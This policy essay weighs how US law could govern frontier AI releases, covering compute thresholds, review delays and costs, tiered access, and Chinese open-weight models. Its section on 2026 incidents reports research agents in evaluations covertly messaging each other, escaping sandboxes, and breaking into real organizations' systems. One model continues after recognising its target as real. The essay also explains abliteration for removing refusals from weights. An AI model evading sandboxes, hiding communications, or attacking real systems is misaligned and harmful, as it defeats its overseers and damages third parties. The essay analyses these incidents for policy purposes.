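However, a court can't block a release it hears about afterward. Alder could publish its weights on a Sunday night, and by Monday the case would be pointless. A court order against publication is also the classic form of prior restraint. If courts decided that weights are speech, the government would probably have to meet something like the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case.

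The Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests a way to combine the two methods. A film censor could hold a film back briefly, but then had to license it or go to court and prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it. Similarly, a developer that planned to publish the weights of a highly capable model would notify the government and wait, perhaps for 30 days. It could then publish unless a judge had extended the delay. Officials would have time to test the model, and a judge who doesn't work for the president would decide any dispute. The developer of a hosted model could offer it to vetted customers during the wait, because the developer could still turn it off.

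## How can rules target misuse without holding back American developers?

A rule's burden on American industry depends mostly on how many developers it covers. A 30-day wait before release would be a small burden if it applied to a few models a year, but a heavy one if it applied to every company that adapts a model for its customers. To set a sensible limit on review time, Congress would first have to decide which models to cover and which dangers officials may consider.

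### Counting operations

Most American proposals cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main advantage of a training compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists.

No public register lists the models above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Many developers don't publish their compute figures, and Epoch AI warns that even its most confident estimates may be three times too high or too low, so a model that it puts at 5 × 10^25 operations could be above the threshold.

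The same forecast reaches more than 200 models by 2030, partly because the largest training runs keep growing, recently by about fivefold a year according to Epoch AI. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then, but their developers would still have to meet the same government reporting and testing requirements.

Meanwhile, cheaper training lets dangerous models slip under the threshold. In its May 2024 reply to the senators' framework, MIRI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. The 32 months from the framework to December 2026 contain four halvings. On that estimate, a developer could now match a 2024 model trained at the threshold with only:

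10^26 ÷ 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

Over time, a fixed threshold covers more harmless models and misses more dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold would address only the first problem.

Heavier computing at the time of use weakens the threshold further. A model can reason about a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Suppose a small model finds a working attack on a program in 2 percent of its attempts. Over 100 attempts, its chance of finding at least one is:

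1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that, given enough computing power when it is run, a model trained with 10^24 operations might do what would otherwise require one trained with 10^26. Hacking suits this method because the attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews imposes any duty based on computing power used after training.

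Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models but make the rule cheaper to evade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the cost of evading it by spreading hardware over sites too small to require registration under any current proposal. The hardware for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $3.8 billion, and few organizations could buy that much unnoticed, but a run of 10^24 operations would need only $1.6 million of hardware, which a small company could afford.

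### Abilities, revenue and spending

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that BIS should look at what a model can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. It said some models trained with a lot of compute pose little threat, while smaller, better ones could pose far more. Order 14409 now takes this approach with its classified hacking benchmark. MIRI also wanted abilities to eventually replace compute as the threshold, but pointed out that a developer can't know a model's abilities before training it. A threshold based only on abilities would therefore give officials no warning of a training run.

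State laws also use a test of company size to protect start-ups, and California and New York now base it on annual revenue. An earlier version of New York's law instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). It also covered smaller models distilled from large ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the final law's scope as identical to California's, apart from a few qualifiers. If New York dropped the distillation clause, it lost a useful safeguard, because a compute threshold misses small copies of large unreleased models.

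| Threshold | Example | Wrongly caught | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in S. 5616 and several later bills | A very large model with no special skill at hacking or biology | A small specialized or distilled model; a model that makes up for its size with heavy computing in use |
| Measured ability | The classified benchmark under Order 14409 | A capable model that its developer sells only to well-vetted defenders | A model whose abilities testers miss, or one that is dangerous in a field they don't test |
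| Revenue | $500 million a year in California and New York | A large company whose only frontier model is harmless | A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell |
| Spending | $100 million on computing power in the earlier New York bill | A company that spends heavily on harmless models | A developer that cheaply copies or fine-tunes someone else's model |

Congress could combine these measures. It could use training compute to determine which developers send the government a short notice, since compute is the only measure available early. A quick test for dangerous abilities could then determine which models, including small ones distilled from large ones, need a full review. Revenue should affect only the paperwork, such as published plans and annual audits. A small laboratory with a dangerous model would get a review but wouldn't have to pay for an auditor every year.

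Officials must also be able to change the numbers quickly. Under S. 2938, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Biometric Update notes that Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. Training methods will probably improve faster than Congress can pass resolutions.

### Which dangers?

The senators kept their list of dangers short and did not set out to create a general AI regulator. Their bill would have Congress declare that the government should address extreme risks while American industry keeps its advantage over foreign adversaries. A short list helps with both aims because developers know what they have to test, and an official who dislikes a company can't look for some other reason to block its model.

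Under the bill, the new office would also have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and reported to Congress within three years, then at least every two years. But it could not have tested for a new danger until Congress changed the law.

MIRI objected that the list left out models that cause harm nobody intended. Such a model might attack a network to get more computing power, or copy its own weights to another machine. MIRI wanted tests for this behavior from training onward, because it can happen before anyone outside the company has access. It also wanted security standards that would prevent a model from escaping as well as being stolen. The best example it had in 2024 was a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened users, which made the danger seem rather remote.

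### The escapes of 2026

Two years later, much better examples emerged. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it never meant to release. In many of the exercises, the models' agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how they got around both restrictions. The agents could install software from an internal store, so they began leaving files there as messages. They then found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the store.

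In July OpenAI ran one of these models on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on those tasks searched elsewhere for answers. On July 10 one agent found and shared 14 exposed login credentials for Hugging Face. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly expected the grading program to require more. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in.

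Anthropic searched its own records and found six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models reached the internet and got into the systems of three real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open by mistake, and the instructions told Claude there was no internet access.

The three models involved behaved differently:

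- Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of it. It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems ran.
- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified the company it reached as real. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reported that Britain's AI Security Institute also found agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in its tests.

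These incidents support MIRI on the main point. Nobody was misusing the models, and a review before release would have come too late, or not at all for the research models. But the senators' short list was only part of the problem, since it already included hacking. The U.S. Senate bill's testing standards would have applied during training and could have covered "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to cyber risks. An official could have used them to require properly sealed test networks. The larger gap was that the bill focused its reviews on release and its security standards mainly on protecting weights and other sensitive information.

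Loss of control would be harder to justify as a reason for refusing a release. MIRI concedes that testing for it is more difficult than testing for misuse, since the tester has to find everything a model might do by itself. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. If release required proof that a model would never escape, an honest official could approve almost nothing.

A less burdensome rule would cover what an inspector can check: whether the test network is sealed, whether someone is monitoring the agents, and how quickly the company reports an escape. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know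 how significant this was. The FRONTIER Act would at least require developers to report a loss of control to the government.

The law should also state explicitly that it covers internal tests. Otherwise, a research exemption could hamper American officials, as one may hamper the European Commission. In early December, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its questions, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

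### What do paperwork and waiting cost?

BIS estimated that its 2024 reporting proposal would take each company about 330 hours a year. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, replied that quarterly reports were too frequent. It asked for one or two a year, and 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

Official estimates of this kind are often too low. A researcher at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours that several rules would take. For a California rule on risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 150 to 240 hours a year after the first year, compared with an official estimate of 18 to 36. Asking chatbots is a weak method, but it gives a pessimistic figure. The largest gap is a factor of about 13. If the BIS estimate is too low by the same factor, each company would need about 4,400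 hours a year, which would cost $880,000 at $200 an hour. A company that has spent $1 billion on AI development, the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a large developer, could easily afford that, but a university laboratory could not.

Waiting is far more expensive. Suppose a developer earns $65 billion a year, about what Anthropic was reportedly earning in August 2026, and a new model would raise its sales by 10 percent. The lost sales would be:

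- for 30 days: 0.1 × $65 billion × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ $530 million
- for 90 days: 0.1 × $65 billion × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.6 billion

The 10 percent figure is an assumption, and some customers would buy later instead of not at all. Even so, the wait would cost hundreds of times as much as the paperwork.

These waits are long by the industry's standards. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, nine models in turn took the lead on its capabilities index between March 31, 2025, and March 5, 2026, or about one every 42 days. A 30-day wait would take up most of that interval, and a 90-day wait would last more than twice as long as the interval. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had Fable 5.1 ready by September, so with a 90-day wait, customers would have received Fable 5 at about the time Fable 5.1 was finished.

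If every developer had to wait for a review before release, new models would come out later but just as often. A new leader would still appear about every six weeks. An office that took 90 days to review each model would have about two of these leading models under review at any time, along with others that never took the lead. If it had staff to review only one model at a time, a queue would form and the delays would grow with every release.

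The easiest way to save time is to start government testing earlier, during the weeks developers already spend on their own final tests. Only the part of the government review that continued after the developer had finished would then delay the launch.

Approving models by default once a deadline passes would keep government understaffing from delaying developers. However, an overworked office could let a harmful model through without reviewing it. That risk is tolerable for a hosted model, but if the weights are to be published, officials would need to be able to ask a judge for more time.

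### Vetted customers first

Tiered release, which Anthropic used for Mythos, lets a developer earn money during the wait and learn how the model behaves with real customers. But every new customer is another way for an attacker to get in. In April 2026, days after the limited release, Anthropic was already investigating a report that an unauthorized group had reached Mythos through a contractor's systems, as Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported. Suppose each of 150 approved organizations has a 1 percent chance of letting an outsider in over a year. The chance that at least one does is:

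1 − 0.99^150 ≈ 0.78

Vetting has to continue after a customer gets access. The developer should watch for unusual use and be able to cut off one organization without interrupting access for others. It should also keep the model's weights on its own servers, since a leaked password is much easier to deal with than a leaked model.

Government influence over the list creates another risk. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who feared that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Early access to a powerful model is worth a lot of money, so officials would be tempted to do this under any president. Letting companies appeal a refusal would reduce the risk.

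### Secrets, newcomers and appeals

A review can also harm a developer by exposing its secrets. S. 2938 would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. S. 5616 would have required less disclosure, but it left the office to write procedures for protecting proprietary information later. The FRONTIER Act would let companies remove trade secrets from their public reports, though the private verifiers who review the largest companies would see everything.

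Government testers rarely need their own copy of the weights because they can work on the developer's machines, even when they want to study a model's internal activity. If they work there, spies have no second copy to steal, and a leak at the agency would give rivals only the test results.

New entrants need practical help. The only help S. 5616 offered them was to let NIST give developers advice and technical assistance. Free government testing for small developers would help more. ITIF pointed out in 2024 that open-source projects often have no clear owner who could file a report. Congress could require whoever pays for the training run to file it.

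People who fine-tune existing models are the hardest group to treat fairly. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule that ignored such small amounts would spare universities but miss someone who retrained a model for weapons work. That person would be unlikely to file a report even if required to. It makes more sense to exempt fine-tuning for ordinary purposes and have the original developer test, before publishing a model's weights, how dangerous a little retraining could make it.

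Appeals protect a developer only if they are quick. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that a final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary of Commerce made a fresh finding. The Secretary would also have to lift the order as soon as the developer met its conditions. Both provisions rightly make the government justify a long ban. However, losing its only product for 90 days could bankrupt a start-up, while a similar ban would barely affect Google. Judges should therefore hear small developers' cases first.

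### Would rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of a compulsory wait argue that Chinese developers would keep working while American ones waited. The gap between them is small. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model on its hacking index, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A 90-day delay is nearly half of that gap.

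Developers could continue their research during a wait before release, using the model internally and training the next one while officials examined it. But the wait would shorten the period in which American companies sell something better than a free Chinese model, so they would lose customers and some of the money that pays for new chips. However, Chinese companies that copy American models by distillation would also have to wait for the release.

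Supporters reply that a disaster or a sudden ban would cost the industry more. In lost sales, though, the June 2026 ban compares favorably with a 30-day wait. The order removed two models that were three days old, and customers could go back to older ones. On the same assumptions as before, 18 days of lost sales would come to about $320 million, which is less than the loss from a single 30-day wait, and the wait would recur with every release. The ban did its main damage by surprising customers, who can plan for a month's delay but not for losing a tool the same day.

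The comparison with a disaster depends on the odds. Four 30-day waits a year would cost the developer in this example about $2.1 billion. If an attack would cost $1 trillion, the waits are worth it only if they reduce the yearly chance of one by at least:

$2.1 billion ÷ $1 trillion ≈ 0.2 percentage points

Nobody has the evidence to say whether a wait before release would reduce the risk of misuse enough to justify the delay. A reduction that large is hard to believe for a routine update, but quite plausible for the first model that gives real help with a pathogen, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. A wait is therefore much easier to defend if it applies only to models that have shown a dangerous ability in a test.

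## Can American rules stop misuse of open-weight and foreign models?

Even a wait limited to models with a proven dangerous ability does little good if attackers can download an equally dangerous model from a company in Beijing. Uren (2026) raised this objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. He thought the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed that anyone could limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, and he agreed.

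This was premature in June. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, models had to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models ran their own code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 never did.

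Five months later the objection is much stronger. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking three new simulated networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Each successful attack cost about $42. As in AISI's earlier tests, the networks had no human defenders.

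Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners on June 9, and just under five months later a model with that level of hacking ability was free to download. If the June restrictions on Mythos 5 were still in force, they would now keep very little from a foreign attacker.

### How long is the lead?

Testers usually measure closed models' lead over open-weight models in months. They take an open-weight model's score, find the first closed model that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* rely largely on tests the two institutes ran themselves. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects its own estimates. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the lead in days, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months,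 according to CAISI evaluation* covers an earlier government test.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI test in April 2026, reported by Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
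| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months |

The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because public test questions, or ones very like them, end up in training data. Z.ai ranked the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

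General ability is also a poor guide to hacking ability. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that K3.1 Pro at launch scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index. But GPT-6 Astra has since completed AISI's hardest simulated network, and K3.1 Pro has not.

For hacking, the lead seems to be about four to seven months. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lead has shrunk since then, though AISI's December result suggests it has roughly held since July. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, so these figures are not a guide to biological weapons, where the lead could be longer or shorter.

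### Safeguards that anyone can remove

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's tests, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but it never refused when they asked it to build an attack on a known flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one, the testers asked again.

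Training models to refuse better would not help for long, because refusal training adjusts a model's weights and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. One method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses requests and when it answers them, finds the pattern that goes with refusing, and removes it from the weights. Downloaded copies also don't come with filters or account checks. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer, but Moonshot tried that with K3.1 Pro and the model is still very capable at hacking.

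### What does one more release add?

A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Anthropic relied on this idea in June when it argued that Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable.

S. 5616, the senators' 2024 bill, would have measured something else. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Alder, the invented American company from earlier sections, then wants to release a slightly better one. Testers give a harmless stand-in for an attack to three groups of 100 people:

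- with no covered model, 6 succeed;
- with the Chinese model, 14 succeed;
- with Alder's model, 15 succeed.

The marginal risk of Alder's release is one percentage point. But anyone in the United States can download the Chinese model, so it counts as a covered model under the U.S. Senate bill, and the baseline excludes it. The bill's test would therefore give an increase of nine points both the day before the Chinese release and the day after. Whether Alder's release looked dangerous would also depend on how much computation the Chinese developer had used. If it had used only 9 × 10^25 operations, its model would fall below the threshold and belong in the baseline, and Alder's increase would drop to one point.

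Relying on marginal risk alone also has a flaw, because small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the success rate by one percentage point over the best model available, an official who looks only at marginal risk might approve all ten, and the rate would rise from 6 percent to 16 percent. Officials therefore need the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous a model is and how urgently defenders should prepare, and marginal risk to judge whether blocking a release would achieve much.

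Marginal risk also depends on how a model is released. If an equally capable model is already free to download, a hosted model with good monitoring may add almost no danger. But an open-weight model that is five months ahead of its rivals gives attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere during those five months.

There is some evidence that open-weight models were not a full substitute for American ones before K3.1 Pro. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases went to some trouble to reach Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model. Those cases leave out any attackers who used an open-weight model instead.

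### What American law can still reach

On paper, S. 5616 would have applied to Moonshot, because it covered any "person" who developed a covered model, whatever their nationality. But the United States would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets, and even more trouble imprisoning its executives.

The bill's ban on release would not have applied to American companies that only distribute or run foreign models. The bill defined "deploy" as something a model's developer does, and a website that stores a copy for download, or a cloud company that runs the model for paying customers, is not the developer unless it trains the model further.

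Cloud companies are the more promising target for regulation. Most users of the largest open-weight models pay these companies to run them, because the chips are expensive. Congress could require the companies to filter dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. That would stop careless criminals, but a more careful one could rent a bare server and load his own copy without the filters, or use a host in another country.

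The White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The government could also ban Chinese models outright. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The Commerce Department imposed a comparable ban in 2024, when it stopped the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. That ban was effective because antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, but a downloaded model needs none. Hospitals would obey a ban on Chinese models, but the people who attack hospitals would ignore it. The government may still have good reasons to keep these models off its own computers, such as fear of hidden flaws, but those reasons are unrelated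 to preventing misuse by terrorists or criminals.

### Agreements with allies and with China

Allies have begun testing foreign models together. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on July 16, the British and American institutes published their joint results on July 23, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights by July 27. That gave defenders a few days' warning. With K3.1 Pro, however, the weights came out 12 days after launch, and AISI did not publish its comparison with Mythos 5 until December 8, more than a month after anyone could download the model.

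Allies could also agree on common rules for companies that host open-weight models, because a criminal refused by a host in one country will look for a host in another. None of these measures would stop a Chinese company from publishing its models, which only the Chinese government can do.

Beijing has reasons to want limits on open weights. People who would attack Chinese hospitals and power plants can download them too, and Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the danger seriously. But Chinese companies also use open weights to win foreign customers who would never send their data to a server in China. Chinese officials would naturally suspect that an American proposal to limit open weights was meant to protect OpenAI and Anthropic.

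An agreement between the United States and China about published weights would be unusually easy to check, because either government could download a model and test it. But by then a violation could not be undone, so both sides would have to test dangerous models before publication and trust each other's results. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrow agreement on AI, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it cost neither country any sales. A limit on open weights would cost sales, and it would have to bind American developers too. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind the leaders on Raschka's count, and not too far behind K3.1 Pro.

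### Preparing defenses during the lead

A lead of some months is worth having even if dangerous abilities will spread anyway, provided that defenders use it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling who has a model becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to do more to reduce the harm an ability can do once many people have it. For attacks on a power grid, that could mean detecting intruders sooner, sharing warnings between companies, and keeping spare equipment and a plan for rapid repairs.

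#### Patching software

Defenders have used some of the available time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos and treats the spike as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale.

Fixing a software flaw can help attackers if the update is slow to reach users. Many programs, including the Firefox browser, have public source code, and the corrected code is often visible before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would have to click only once. More fixes therefore give attackers more clues, and software makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

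Users then have to install the update. Suppose a hospital network repairs 15 percent of its remaining vulnerable machines each month. After a five-month lead, the share still vulnerable would be:

0.85^5 ≈ 0.44

At 40 percent a month, it would be about 8 percent. An organization like this hospital would benefit more from a faster repair schedule than from another month of lead.

#### Screening DNA orders

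Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This works regardless of which AI model the buyer used, if any, so it is one of the few biological defenses that open weights don't weaken directly.

AI can still help a buyer disguise an order for dangerous DNA. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed many of them. The team had warned the software's makers before publishing, which gave them time to improve it. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

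Federal policy has moved more slowly. A 2024 framework was supposed to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Even the original framework would not have covered privately funded buyers, who are the greatest concern.

#### Early access for defenders

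Access to the best closed models has given some defenders a long head start. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview from April, almost seven months before anyone could download K3.1 Pro, although the June order interrupted their work. Defenders outside the program had to wait until June for Fable, whose filters blocked some legitimate security work.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's leading closed models in 2027, Martin reports. Those closed models include the two from OpenAI that have completed AISI's hardest network. The 30-day government review under Order 14409 would take up only a small part of the time before then. Most of the remaining months should go to defenders who are slow to repair their systems.

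### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release point first to price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek was the weakest of the three. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that for routine work, open models can cost up to 50 times less than the leading closed ones. Open models are also good enough to compete with closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

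Krikorian suspects this is why the heads of American AI companies lobby against open weights, as he argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). He may well be right about their motives, but a company that fears a competitor can still be correct that the competitor's product is dangerous. Mozilla also has an interest, since it built its reputation on open software.

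Publishing weights also gives users control. A company that runs its own copy keeps its data private, and no developer or government can switch the model off. Fable's customers lost access that way in June. Researchers can also study how the model works inside, as AISI's staff do. Mozilla's examples include a speech model for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal.

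Open models can help defenders. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses how companies manage AI risks, told The Next Web that this was overstated. He said a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's argument is stronger for now, because most organizations install updates slowly.

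Most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. A rule limited to weights that give serious help with an attack would not affect the cassava app. But it would take a cheap and very capable model away from American businesses, or push them toward a Chinese one. These drawbacks are easiest to justify while an American model is more capable than anything people can already download. Once an equally capable foreign model is public, keeping the American weights private protects hardly anyone, and the rule should let the developer publish them.
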